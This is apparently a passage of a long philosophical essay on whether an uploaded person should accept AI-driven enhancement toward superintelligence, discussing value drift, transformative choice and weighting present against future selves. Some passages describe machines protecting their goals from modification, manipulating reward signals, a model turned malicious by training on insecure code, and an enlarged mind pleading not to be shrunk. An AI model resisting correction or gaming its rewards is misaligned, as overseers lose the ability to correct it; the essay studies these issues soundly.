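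The room for growth may also be finite. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky calculates how long a person could last if their life had to get 2 percent better every year. He supposes that the value of a life increases as the cube of the brain's size, so a brain ten times as large makes life a thousand times better. At 2 percent a year, that takes about 350 years. The observable universe contains around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, which would allow 80 tenfold increases and a life of about 28,000 years if the brain started as a single atom. A human brain already has about 10<sup>26</sup> atoms, which leaves 54 increases and roughly 19,000 years. At 1 percent a year, a person could last about twice as long.

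The assumptions are rough. When Yudkowsky raised the shortage of atoms with Hanson, Hanson replied that he knew of no law limiting the economic value of an atom. People might also be happy with improving by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. Yudkowsky thinks that minds growing that way could last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology.

Bostrom has a similar thought about discoveries. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Johnathan Bi, 2025), he said that people with extremely long lives might want to spread out the great questions instead of learning all the answers at once. "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity", he said, and people might save some of it for special occasions, like rare champagne.

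Whether a person loses anything by growing fast depends on what makes the growth good. She could pass through as many stages and make as many discoveries as someone who grows slowly, only in fewer years. She loses nothing by hurrying if a discovery is good mainly because she has made it, but she'll get less from each one if she also needs time to enjoy it and to let it change how she sees the rest of her life. This reason for growing slowly would apply even if nothing threatened her identity.

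### A century in 36.5 days

An upload could run faster than a human brain. If Ines's upload ran 1,000 times faster, she would experience a century in 36.5 days. She could leave ten years between enhancements and still complete ten of them in what her husband would experience as little more than a month.

She needs subjective time, the time she experiences, to absorb a change and notice how it affects her, but calendar time matters more for her husband. She would live through 11 months while he slept for eight hours, and 19 years while he was away for a week. A ten-second pause in his conversation would last nearly three hours for her. Even if she changed slowly by her own sense of time, she could become a stranger to him within a month.

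If she wants to grow slowly by both measures, she has to run at about his speed, at least while they are together. Running faster would also bring her to the limits of growth sooner. At 1,000 times human speed, the kind of life Yudkowsky describes would use up its 19,000 years in 19 calendar years, and she would run short of atoms before that, because they couldn't reach her faster than light.

### Staying slow while others race

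Other people's choices may make a slow pace hard to keep. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes an "enhanced rat race" in which enhancements improve so quickly that each generation of enhanced people risks losing out to the next. He considers the danger that people could become socially and technologically obsolete by their early twenties. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that supporters of enhancement need to deal with this problem, but denies that it settles whether enhancement is worthwhile overall.

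Sparrow's race depends on people being unable to upgrade old enhancements, or able to do so only at great expense (Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal, *Editor's Pick*, 2015). Ines could presumably have any later improvement she wanted, and her AI houses and feeds her no matter how she compares with her neighbours. She might still lose friends, prestige or influence over shared decisions if she waited. The race would be less desperate than Sparrow's, but it could be just as hard to stay out of for someone whose friends were leaving her behind.

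How hard it is to agree on a slow pace depends on what people want. If Ines and her friends mainly want to stay together, each has reason to go slowly as long as the others do, and a promise that everyone can check may be enough. If some of them want to be ahead, they gain by breaking the promise, and the agreement will probably need enforcing. Ines's AI could also reduce what a fast grower gained, for instance by protecting slower people from manipulation and keeping their votes equal. Taking more than a fair share of matter might not help a fast grower much either, since in Yudkowsky's calculation ten times as many atoms adds only another 350 years.

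A shared limit would still burden people who want to go faster. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* thought that "Anything worth waiting for is worth having right now." A mathematician who wants to understand something beyond human minds might reasonably resent waiting two centuries to give other people's marriages time to adjust.

The burden of the limit also depends on whether it is measured in calendar time or subjective time. If everyone may take one step per calendar year, an upload running at 1,000 times human speed has to wait 1,000 subjective years between steps, unless she slows down. If everyone may take one step per subjective year, she can take 1,000 steps while people with biological brains take one, so the limit doesn't keep their levels of enhancement close.

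Yudkowsky's idea of running fast growers more slowly avoids some of this. Suppose the mathematician wants to take ten steps in each year he experiences, while everyone else takes one. If he runs at a tenth of their speed, he can do that and still take only one step per calendar year, as they do. But he experiences only one year for every ten of theirs, so he misses most of what his friends say and do.

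The case for limiting enhancement is weaker for people who have little to lose from fast enhancement. Agar agrees with Danaher that children born into a posthuman society wouldn't face the conflict between present and future selves that worries Agar in the case of adults. Limiting these children's enhancement could protect the people around them, but not an earlier human self, because the children never had one.

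## Whether a person's values survive the growth of their mind

However slowly Ines's mind grows, she could end up remembering everything about her first fifty years without caring about any of it. Value drift is a change in what a mind cares about that its earlier self would not endorse, and it can happen while most psychological links survive. A superintelligence that kept nine-tenths of Ines's psychology but lost her kindness would be more closely connected to her than most adults are to the children they once were, but she might still wish it had never existed. Value drift also matters to other people, because if Ines became cruel, she could do far more harm as a superintelligence than as a schoolteacher.

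### Gandhi and the pill

A well-known argument holds that capable minds will protect their values without being told to. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro developed it for machines, predicting in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification. A later version, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), describes a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible against good players. If someone offered to make it want to win at draughts instead, the robot would predict that it would then stop playing chess. It would refuse, because it judges that future by the goal it has now. It doesn't need any special attachment to its goal, because keeping the goal is a good way to win more chess games.

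On the discussion site LessWrong, the user erratio describes the human equivalent. Gandhi is a perfect pacifist, and someone offers him a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him but leave his other values alone. He refuses because he doesn't want his future self to do things he now finds abhorrent, even though he would feel fine about them afterwards.

The argument applies only to a mind that foresees how a change would affect its later actions and judges them by its present values. A mind that cared only about how satisfied it would be later might take the pill, or swap a difficult goal for an easy one. Even a mind that judges by its present values sometimes has reason to change them. For instance, if others could see that it had made itself hate giving in to blackmail, they would gain nothing by threatening it. erratio asks whether it would be right to force the pill on Gandhi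 if a serial killer were hiding under his bed. Gandhi would presumably rather die, since he would have to give up something he values more than his life to save it.

Ines would refuse a pill that stopped her loving her husband. The AI is instead offering her a better memory and a quicker mind, and she doesn't know how either might affect her marriage. Omohundro's argument gives her a motive to protect her values, but she can't act on it unless she knows what they are and which changes threaten them.

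### Values without a list

The chess robot's programmers could write down its goal, but nobody could find Ines's values written down in her brain. Her patience with a slow pupil depends on sympathy, habit, professional pride, how well she slept and what she thinks the head teacher would say, and she may not know how much each contributes. If an enhancement removed her need for other people's approval, she might welcome it and then find that she was less patient.

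Omohundro expects self-improving machines to resolve such conflicts. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), a talk on Omohundro's paper, gives the example of a machine that wants to play both chess and draughts and has to decide how to weigh them. It can do this with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Ines could ask the AI to help her write one. She would then have to say how many evenings with her husband are worth one pupil's success, although she has never traded them at a fixed rate and may not want to. Her larger mind would also have a reason to protect any mistake in the numbers.

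### Parts that depend on one another

Yudkowsky wants people's minds to grow, but warns that the human brain is a poor starting point. Its parts evolved to work with one another as they are, without any selection for being easy to upgrade. If an AI enlarged one faculty, the change could disrupt others that nobody meant to alter.

People with Williams syndrome, who are missing a small piece of chromosome 7, show how the relative sizes of brain regions might affect someone's attitudes. They are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers. The back of their cerebral cortex is smaller than normal, but the frontal lobes are largely spared. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggests that signals from the frontal lobes, including some social emotions, therefore have more influence than the weaker signals from elsewhere. If he is right, changing the relative size of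 two regions can change how a person feels about everyone they meet. The evidence is limited, though, because these people's brains developed differently from the beginning. An adult brain might adapt to new capacity, especially if the AI added it a little at a time.

Evolution's failure to provide an enhancement may also be a warning. If a change would bring only benefits and could easily have arisen by mutation, Bostrom suggests asking why people don't already have it. A drug that improves memory might use up some limited capacity or make people forget something else. Often the reason is no cause for concern. A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but neither would be a problem for an upload. Evolution also favoured whatever left more descendants, which isn't Ines's goal. These answers make some enhancements look safer, but they don't show that the enhancements would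 leave her values unchanged.

Speeding up every part of an upload equally, or adding neurons everywhere in the same proportion, should disturb the balance least. But neither is likely to make Ines superintelligent. She would probably need a new cognitive architecture, with faculties that have no counterpart in her present brain and so no established relation to her sympathy or conscience.

Language models provide a loose analogy. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with security flaws without mentioning them. It then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class. In 2026, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn found that training models on ordinary misuse similarly affected what they said about oversight.

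These experiments show that when a system has learned all its behaviour together, a change aimed at one kind of behaviour can also alter others. Ines's brain also learned its habits together, but the two cases may have little else in common. The researchers trained the models on examples of how to behave, whereas her AI would add capacity and try to preserve everything else. A model's answers to test questions are also much weaker evidence of its values, if it has any, than Ines's thirty years of teaching are of hers.

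### When the old terms stop applying

A larger mind can also lose a value by understanding the world better. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that models the world using only classical physics and whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The machine still has its goal but can no longer determine what the goal refers to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that an agent uses to describe the world.

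De Blanc tested a solution on a very simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand, and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at one of the ends. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. A program searched for the translation between the old and new models of the corridor that best preserved what the agent would see and where each step would take it. This translation matched the old right-hand end to the new one, so the agent kept its goal.

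Other goals would have fared less well. The program matched the middle of the five places about equally to each of the two inner places in the old corridor, and the fourth place to the old third. An agent that had wanted to stand in the old third place would now prefer the fourth and value the middle about half as much. Nobody can say whether it had wanted this all along. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies, and Ines's picture of the world is large.

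People face such crises too. Someone who wanted to save souls may stop believing in souls, and then has to decide whether they had cared about people's characters, their happiness or nothing real. Ines wants her husband to live freely and make up his own mind. Once she is a superintelligence, she may foresee nearly everything he decides and see each decision as the product of a hundred small causes. She could conclude that freedom was always a matter of acting for his own reasons, which he still does. Or she could conclude that he never had any freedom to respect, and start arranging his life for him. The facts about his brain would be the same in either case, so she couldn't choose between these conclusions through better knowledge alone.

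### Pleasure, power and distance

An agent can avoid ontological crises if its goal concerns only its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because those don't change when its theories do. De Blanc notes that humans and other animals rely partly on such rewards. He finds this design unsatisfactory for a machine, since the signal is only a proxy for what the builders want, and the machine may learn to manipulate it.

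An upload could do the same. Ines enjoys teaching partly because her brain rewards her when a pupil understands something. If she could edit the upload, she could have the reward without the pupil. Omohundro's argument suggests she would refuse, as long as she cares about the pupils themselves, and he expects machines to protect both their goals and the systems that measure their success. She is more likely to give in a little at a time. She might turn down her boredom so that she can mark essays, and then her guilt about cancelling dinner, because she has a good reason to cancel. Each adjustment would help her do something she values. But boredom and guilt also help her notice when she is neglecting something, and without them she might not realize that she had stopped seeing her friends.

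A simple hedonist would accept most of this, even if Ines lost interest in everything except the enjoyment. Anyone else should see the ability to edit her own rewards as one of the most dangerous things the AI could give her.

Her situation would change her as well, even if nobody touched her motives. At present, people tell her when she is being unfair, and she needs their goodwill. With a much larger mind, she would need very little from them and could out-argue anyone who complained. She might become impatient, then condescending, then indifferent. She wouldn't be all-powerful, because the AI would remain more capable than she was for most of her growth. Friends who grew with her could also still tell her that she was wrong, so the danger is greatest for someone who grows alone.

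In a harsher world, competition would also push people into changes they knew were dangerous. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers a market crowded with uploads, where those that fall slightly behind can't afford to keep running. If an alteration made uploads more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values, competition could force most of them to adopt it. Ines's AI supports her whatever she does, so she can refuse such an alteration.

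### Asking the schoolteacher

Small, reversible steps protect Ines's values only if she wants to reverse the bad steps, and she makes that decision after they have already changed her. Suppose each step makes her slightly less kind. She would notice little difference from one step to the next, and by the time the loss was large, she might not mind it.

The AI could store a copy of Ines as she was on the day of her upload and wake the copy after every tenth step. The copy would spend a week with the larger mind, compare it with herself, and decide whether the process should continue. She would still have the schoolteacher's values, because nothing would have happened to her since the upload.

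Shulman describes several methods that would help, although he doesn't propose a panel of copies to approve upgrades. Testers could put copies of an upload through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly. A mind that behaves well only when it knows someone is watching would struggle to fool these tests, because the testers could run the same situation many times and vary one detail. Copies that had worked for a while could agree to be deleted and replaced from the same saved state, so their values wouldn't have time to diverge.

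Suppose twelve copies of Ines, the schoolteacher, form a jury. They could examine different parts of the larger mind's conduct, but they would share all her blind spots, so their agreement would count for much less than agreement among twelve different people. Shulman suggests that countries that don't trust each other could enforce treaties with joint teams of copies from each side. Similarly, a jury that included copies of Ines's husband, an old colleague and someone who had never liked her would be harder to mislead.

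None of the jurors could follow most of what the larger mind thought. If they asked why it no longer visits Ines's sister, it could give an answer that persuaded all of them, whether or not it was true. Resetting the jury regularly would prevent it from being gradually persuaded over the years, but would also prevent it from learning anything. Ines might have excellent reasons for a change that take twenty years to understand, and a jury reset more often than that would reject the change every time.

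If uploads are conscious, the members of the jury would also be people. Shulman points out that on some views of survival, deleting an upload and replacing it with last night's copy is no worse than forgetting a night out. On other views, Ines would have created a woman to answer a question and then killed her. Testing the enhancements on copies could be even worse, because Shulman expects most experimental alterations to leave an upload impaired or mentally ill. The AI might avoid this if it could predict the effects without running a conscious mind. Some kinds of madness could also take years to appear, so a short test might miss them.

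### Vouching for a cleverer mind

Each version of Ines has to decide whether to trust the next, cleverer one. Researchers have studied the same problem in machines that rewrite themselves. In the interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Fallenstein explains it with a machine that acts only when it can prove that the action will lead to a good outcome. To justify building an improved version of itself that follows the same rule, the machine would try to reason that the new version will do only what it has proved to be good, so everything it does will be good.

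That last step assumes that whatever the new version proves is true. Both versions use the same system of proof, so the old one would have to prove that its own system proves only true things. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that no consistent, sufficiently strong formal system can do this. The machine can prove many particular things about its successor, but it can't prove this general claim, even if the successor's rules are identical to its own.

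The maker also can't avoid the difficulty by checking each of the successor's future actions in advance, because if it could work them all out, it would have little need for a cleverer successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who studied the problem in 2013, therefore required any solution to allow for a successor whose actions its maker can't predict. The maker has to rely instead on general facts about how the successor chooses.

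Löb's theorem doesn't apply in the same way to minds that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this to study when an agent would leave its later self alone. They define an earlier self as trusting a later one if, given the chance to modify the later self, it wouldn't prefer to. They prove that a certain kind of agent, which chooses whatever it expects to have the best results, never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that success depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, and that its separate decisions don't work against each other. They are dissatisfied with the second assumption because it nearly amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They say that such theorems are still a long way from being of practical use as advice.

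Ines doesn't reason by formal proof, so she may not care about Löb's theorem. Someone like her might feel she could check every step herself, given enough time and care. Fallenstein thinks this person is probably wrong, because small risks add up. If a mind rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has a one in 100 billion chance of changing its goals, it has about a 99 percent chance of keeping them. Fallenstein knows of no way to be that confident in each rewrite except by proving theorems and having a computer check them.

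Ines may need far fewer steps. Suppose she takes 500, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of permanently spoiling her values. She then has about a 61 percent chance of keeping her values intact. To raise that to 99 percent, the risk at each step would have to be about one in 50,000, and it's hard to believe that anyone could judge so small a risk by introspection. Her odds are better if she can detect and reverse most mistakes. She could also make only changes that are easy to check, but she might run out of safe ones long before she became a superintelligence, and have to stop.

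She might reply that people change their minds all the time and remain decent. Muehlhauser went from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which transformed how he weighed evidence, but he points out that his brain kept learning from reward in the same way. Fallenstein adds that a person may become an environmentalist or stop being one, but people don't come to believe that all everyday tools must be triangular. Ordinary changes of mind happen within a shared human design, which Ines would be changing.

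### What the AI could keep steady

Ines has an advantage over a mind that must improve itself unaided. Her AI is already more capable than she will be for most of her growth, so it can assess each new version of her. When it enlarges one faculty, it could adjust the five others that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. It could also warn her that a particular memory upgrade would make her colder, which a jury of schoolteachers could not have predicted.

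This is probably the best safeguard she could have. It depends on whether she can trust the AI's account of what it is doing, and on what she has asked it to preserve. If she tells it to make sure she always loves her husband, it could presumably keep her loving him whatever he did and whatever she learned about him. Most people want their love to last, but they also want it to remain a response to the other person. A love that could survive anything, including his becoming vicious, would have less to do with him. So she'd want the AI to prevent her values from changing only when the reasons for the change are bad.

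### Drift or learning

Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill would apply equally to a bad man. A committed slaveholder would refuse a pill that made him see his slaves as equals, and it would be a disaster if he became superintelligent with his values intact. Most adults are glad they didn't keep the values they had at fifteen. So Ines can't treat every change in values as a loss.

One way to tell learning from drift is to ask how a person's values changed. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives examples of changes that come from understanding more. One person wants revenge on a rival family, the Capulets, until a long talk about what revenge does to a society changes his mind. Another believes she wants to ban green shoes out of pure goodness, but drops the idea when a record of her emotions shows how bitter she is towards the people who wear them. Both changed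 their minds because more facts, more time to think or better self-knowledge let them act on something they already cared about.

Gandhi could likewise come to accept killing in self-defence because he had heard a good argument, or because he had taken the pill. Either way he would hold the same opinion, but only the argument would have given his earlier self a reason to agree. Ines could use this as a test if her larger mind stopped caring about poetry. The AI could work out whether her earlier self would have stopped too, given the same knowledge and time to think. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to consult people's considered wishes in much this way.

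The test is clearest when a change comes from damage or a side effect. If an enhancement weakened her empathy and she then lost interest in her pupils, no new fact about them would explain the loss, and restoring her empathy would probably restore her interest. The test is less clear when the enhancement itself improves her understanding. Suppose the enhanced Ines can picture the lives of ten thousand strangers as vividly as she once pictured her husband's, and now gives most of her time to them and very little to him. She has learned something true about the strangers, who were always as real as he was. At fifty, she might admit that a better person would live that way and still dread becoming that person.

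The AI also has to decide how much the imagined schoolteacher may learn. If she learns only a few facts, she will reject changes she would accept if she understood them. If she learns everything the larger mind knows, she becomes that mind and agrees with it. In between, her verdict may depend on which arguments she hears first. People also sometimes set out to acquire values they can't yet fully appreciate, as when someone takes up opera hoping to come to love it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, and it would be a mistake to count it as drift just because the beginner couldn't have explained what was good about opera.

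Ines can still sort many cases without a perfect test. She should be suspicious of a change that nobody intended, that came with an unrelated upgrade, or that makes life easier for her larger mind. She has more reason to accept a change if people who started with different values reached the same view, or if she can explain at least part of the reason to someone who hasn't changed. Many other changes will remain that neither she nor the schoolteacher could confidently classify, and there will probably be more of them as her mind grows.

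Staying human wouldn't keep her values fixed either. Over several centuries of good health, with an AI finding her companions and answering her questions, she could easily lose interest in teaching, or in her husband. But people have lived through changes like these before, and her friends would understand them well enough to argue with her.

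## Whether it can be rational to choose a change one cannot foresee

Ines has to decide whether to let her values change before she can see how they would change. People usually choose by imagining how each option would turn out, judging how good that would be, and taking into account how likely it is. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this method fails for some of the most important choices, including several common ones.

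### The vampires' advice

In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), Dracula appears at midnight and offers to make someone a vampire. She has to answer within moments and will never get another chance. She has already talked to his followers, who are charming and love their new lives. A friend who has become a vampire is sure she would be happy too, but says she can't understand why without becoming one.

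A person deciding whether to become a vampire can't know what a vampire's life is like, just as someone who has only ever seen black, white and grey can't know what red looks like. The person also can't rely on their present values to judge that life, because becoming a vampire will change what they care about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches people something they couldn't learn any other way and changes their values, and she calls choosing such an experience a transformative choice. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

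*The Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) shows that the two problems can occur separately. Someone who has never tasted durian, which some people love and others find repulsive, can't decide by taste whether to have it or pineapple for breakfast. The stakes are low, so they may as well try it. A person who loves living without children has a harder problem. Suppose all the research shows that people like her are far more satisfied once they become parents. She then has good evidence of how the change would turn out, but acting on it would replace the person she is with someone whose preferences she doesn't share.

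Some philosophers think future parents know more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry mentions people who have helped raise a much younger sibling, and people who can imagine parenthood by scaling up from babysitting. Ines could do something similar for the early steps of her growth. She remembers when algebra first made sense to her, and she can imagine many more moments like that. But she has no experience she could scale up to imagine thoughts that don't fit in a human brain.

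Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, argue that for some radical enhancements the gap may be impossible to bridge even in principle. Millions of parents can describe parenthood to people with brains like theirs, but nobody has had an IQ of 500. The change in values is also more extreme. A woman who expects to care more about her baby than her career can at least describe that change. Ines may come to care most about something she has no concept of, so she can't list it as a possibility or estimate how likely it is.

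Lyreskog and McKeown conclude that a person may be unable to choose such an enhancement rationally, in the sense of picking what she expects to be best by her own values. They don't think this justifies a ban, since people are free to make similar choices, such as having children, and they allow that she could have other kinds of reasons for choosing it.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul answers that people should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, rather than try to predict which life they would enjoy more. Ines can know whether she wants to find out even though she cannot foresee the result. Lyreskog and McKeown accept that wanting to find out could make an enhancement rational. They say that supporters of enhancement rarely give such a reason, although Bostrom's story of the valley comes close to one.

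But Ines would also discover something by becoming one of Agar's pod people, and she doesn't want that discovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard objects that Paul's answer gives people no way to value one discovery above another. To rule out the pod people, Ines needs some idea of which new lives would be good, and the problem Paul raised was that she has none. Curiosity is also a weak reason to give her husband, who will have to live with the result. She might satisfy her curiosity in a week, while the change could last for centuries.

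### Values she only partly grasps

Callard's idea of aspiration gives Ines a way to prefer some discoveries to others. A beginner who takes up opera hoping to love it has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) adds that someone who signs up for a music appreciation class must already care a little about the music, or she wouldn't enrol.

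This describes the first part of Ines's path well. She already enjoys the little mathematics she knows and suspects there is much more to enjoy. If the AI gives her a better working memory and she then studies hard, she can check as she goes whether the subject is what she hoped for. Callard thinks even parenthood is less abrupt than Paul suggests, because people often spend years thinking about and preparing for it.

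The later part is harder to justify in this way. An aspiring music lover dimly grasps the value she is after and can learn from people who already appreciate it. Ines, while still a schoolteacher, has no such grasp of an emotion that no human brain can produce. After thirty enhancements she might dimly grasp it and aspire to feel it. Each version of her could therefore have a good proleptic reason to take the next step, even though the schoolteacher has no such reason to want the final result.

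### When ordinary rules stop working

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought it a mistake to expect one theory to cover every decision. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for atoms and for the universe as a whole. Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates small decisions with a shopper who faces a shelf of identical boxes of corn flakes and just picks one, since deliberating would be silly. Big decisions change the person who makes them and are hard to reverse, and Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone could make them by working out which option is best.

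Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. Eventually he had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. Before the birth he didn't want to become someone with a father's preferences, but afterwards he approved of having them. She asks how anyone could say whether he chose correctly, and "on whose behalf".

Her practical advice is to be reasonable where one can't be rational, by making the change less abrupt and easier to reverse. A couple unsure about marriage can live together first. Ines could follow this advice by growing in small steps, but it leaves open how far she should go. Small steps can add up, as they do in love. Nobody is transformed by smiling at a stranger, having coffee with them or going to dinner, yet decades later a person may have a life and a character they could not have imagined. Most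 people are glad that love works like this. If Ines grew in the same way, she might become a superintelligence without ever deciding to.

### Asking those who have changed

Suppose a thousand people accepted the second offer before Ines, and all recommend it. Some philosophers would tell her to trust their recommendations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from these philosophers in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience, though nobody can describe it, and it seems rational to look.

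But the box doesn't change what people value. A vampire may praise the life because Dracula's bite changed what vampires want, and the pod people recommend theirs just as warmly. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses the same difficulty for governments that steer people's choices, since a person may approve of the steering afterwards only because it changed their values.

Unanimous praise is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and mixed reports could be more useful. Many astronauts have described seeing the Earth from space as a profound experience that made them feel closer to humankind. But Buzz Aldrin returned from the Moon with "no sense of calling" and struggled with alcoholism for many years. Since the experience doesn't make everyone praise it, the praise it does receive is stronger evidence. Similarly, Ines should take the satisfied majority more seriously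 if some of the thousand regretted their choice and could say why.

Paul also objects that a person who decides by other people's ratings isn't deciding from her own point of view. *Arguing with the Vampire* (Bloom, 2019) identifies the main disagreement as how far data about other people should guide such a choice. Ines could use other people's reports without letting them choose for her, because she would still have to judge whom to believe and how much their satisfaction should matter to her.

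### Weighing the schoolteacher against the superintelligence

Even a perfectly reliable report does not solve the problem of the childless woman, who knows that her future self would disagree with her. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child when he wrote about this problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self decides for the whole group by taking a weighted average of how good each self thinks an outcome is.

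Suppose the present Ines rates staying human at 10 and becoming superintelligent at 4. The superintelligence she would become rates staying at 1 and changing at 20. If *w* is the weight of the present self, and the future self gets the rest, then:

- Staying is worth 10*w* + 1(1 − *w*), or 1 + 9*w*.
- Changing is worth 4*w* + 20(1 − *w*), or 20 − 16*w*.

Changing wins when 20 − 16*w* is greater than 1 + 9*w*, which means that *w* must be below 0.76.

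| Weight of the present self | Staying | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.76 | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 12 |

So Ines could give her present self three times the weight of her future self and still have reason to change. But this result depends on assumptions that are easy to dispute. One is that the two selves rate outcomes on the same scale, and nobody knows how to compare their scales. If the larger mind feels everything ten times as strongly, its ratings become 10 and 200, and changing scores higher whenever *w* is below about 0.97.

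It is also odd to count what the superintelligence thinks of staying, since it will never exist if Ines stays. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, holds that how a person would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what is good for them. In Pettigrew's own formula, the value of each outcome likewise depends on the selves who exist in it. Suppose Ines would go on rating her human life at 10 if she stayed. Staying is then worth 10 whatever the weights, and changing is worth more only if *w* is below 0.625.

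According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul's deeper complaint is that the method treats Ines's future self as another person whose interests she must balance against her own. This may be less of a fault here than for parenthood, because a new parent is plainly the same person as before, while it is doubtful that the superintelligence would be Ines.

### What fixes the weight

Pettigrew finds very few rules of rationality that could settle how much weight each self should get. He suggests that people consider how closely they are connected to each self, such as through shared memories and values, or because one self benefits from another's sacrifices. He also thinks it can be reasonable to give weight to past selves. If Ines gave up a great deal in her twenties to train as a teacher, she may owe her younger self something.

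Suppose she ignores her past selves and counts her future self in proportion to the psychological links it keeps. If half the links survive, the future self counts half as much as the present one, and *w* is about 0.67. On the original ratings, she should then change only if the larger mind keeps more than about 32 percent of her links. If each step removes 5 percent of the remaining links, she can take at most 22 steps. But the Ines of step 22 could apply the same rule and find another 22 steps worth taking, so a series of Ineses could go much further than the first was willing to go.

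Agar would give the superintelligence a say only if Ines already expects to become it. In the same way, a child who somehow resolved never to grow up would escape the authority of their adult self.

This doesn't help Ines much, because what she expects depends on what she decides. If she plans to stay human, *w* is 1, and staying scores 10 to changing's 4. If she plans to grow and therefore counts both selves equally, changing scores 12 to staying's 5.5. Agar's rule favors whichever plan she already has, so she can't use it to choose between them.

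Bostrom would have the schoolteacher ask what she would value if she were fully acquainted with both lives. He points out that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He concludes that people who have become paraplegic are usually the better judges of whether such a life is worth living. By this reasoning, the superintelligence's opinion should count for a great deal, since it remembers being a schoolteacher and knows what a larger mind is like.

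But someone who becomes paraplegic keeps much the same mind and learns that a fear was exaggerated. Ines can learn what superintelligent thought is like only by acquiring a mind capable of it, and value drift could change her standards in the process. The larger mind might also remember her enjoyment of a detective story without being able to enjoy one. Each would then be a poor judge of the other's life.

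Blackford thinks people have no real alternative to choosing by their present values. This sets *w* at 1, but it doesn't necessarily favour staying, because most people's present values include some willingness to let those values change. If Ines admires people who keep growing, her own rating of the second offer may be much higher than 4. Blackford thinks this openness gets people through ordinary upheavals, but he admits that it doesn't entirely solve the problem for something as unprecedented as radical enhancement, which he takes as a reason to proceed in small steps.

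She might also settle the matter by committing herself to one option. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, distinguishes between changes that result from a choice and changes that people make in themselves by choosing. When a person's other reasons don't settle what to do, Chang thinks she can put her will behind one option and so become someone for whom it is the right one. The idea that willing something can create or strengthen a reason for it is controversial, but it fits Ines's position. There seems to be no existing fact about how much her future self matters to her, so she may simply have to decide.

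### A forecast or a trial

A trustworthy superintelligence could improve on ordinary testimony. Pettigrew uses made-up figures to show why averages are a poor guide. If 10 percent of parents rate parenthood at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 30 percent at −12, the average is −0.8, but someone who loves children, or who worries a lot, may rate it much higher or lower. He recommends allowing for such differences and for one's uncertainty about them. The AI knows Ines extremely well, so it could forecast her rating with far less guesswork.

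The superintelligence still couldn't tell her what a life rated at 20 is like, or how much weight to give the self who rates it. It might also influence her answer by how it described the options. She would probably be pleased with whichever choice it steered her towards, so her later approval couldn't show that it had left the decision to her.

The AI could instead let her try the larger mind for a week and then restore her old one. Bostrom's essay opens with the philosopher George Berkeley's warning that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would loathe returning to the world, even to sit on its brightest throne. Paul points out that some choices only seem reversible, because people can undo the action but not the experience. Ines might come home with a lasting sense that her life was small, and if the AI erased that feeling along with the rest of the experience, the trial would have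 taught her nothing.

If the AI restored her brain but left her memories of the week, she could remember only what a human brain can hold. She might recall that she had understood something wonderful but not what it was, as people sometimes do on waking from a dream. She might find a note in her own handwriting that said "Do it." She would still be relying on testimony, though it would be better than a vampire's because she would have her old values back and could ask whether she still trusted the writer.

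She would also have to agree with the AI beforehand on when the trial ends. By the sixth day, the larger mind may beg the AI not to shrink it. The AI would then have to either overrule a mind that knows far more than the schoolteacher who made the agreement, or give way, which would mean the trial was never reversible.

Short trials of small enhancements should work much better. If Ines spends a month with a fine musician's ear, she will later remember which pieces moved her and roughly why, even when she can no longer hear everything she heard then. She therefore learns most from trials of the early steps, where she needs them least, and learns less as the mind she tries out becomes less like her own.

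### Staying is a leap as well

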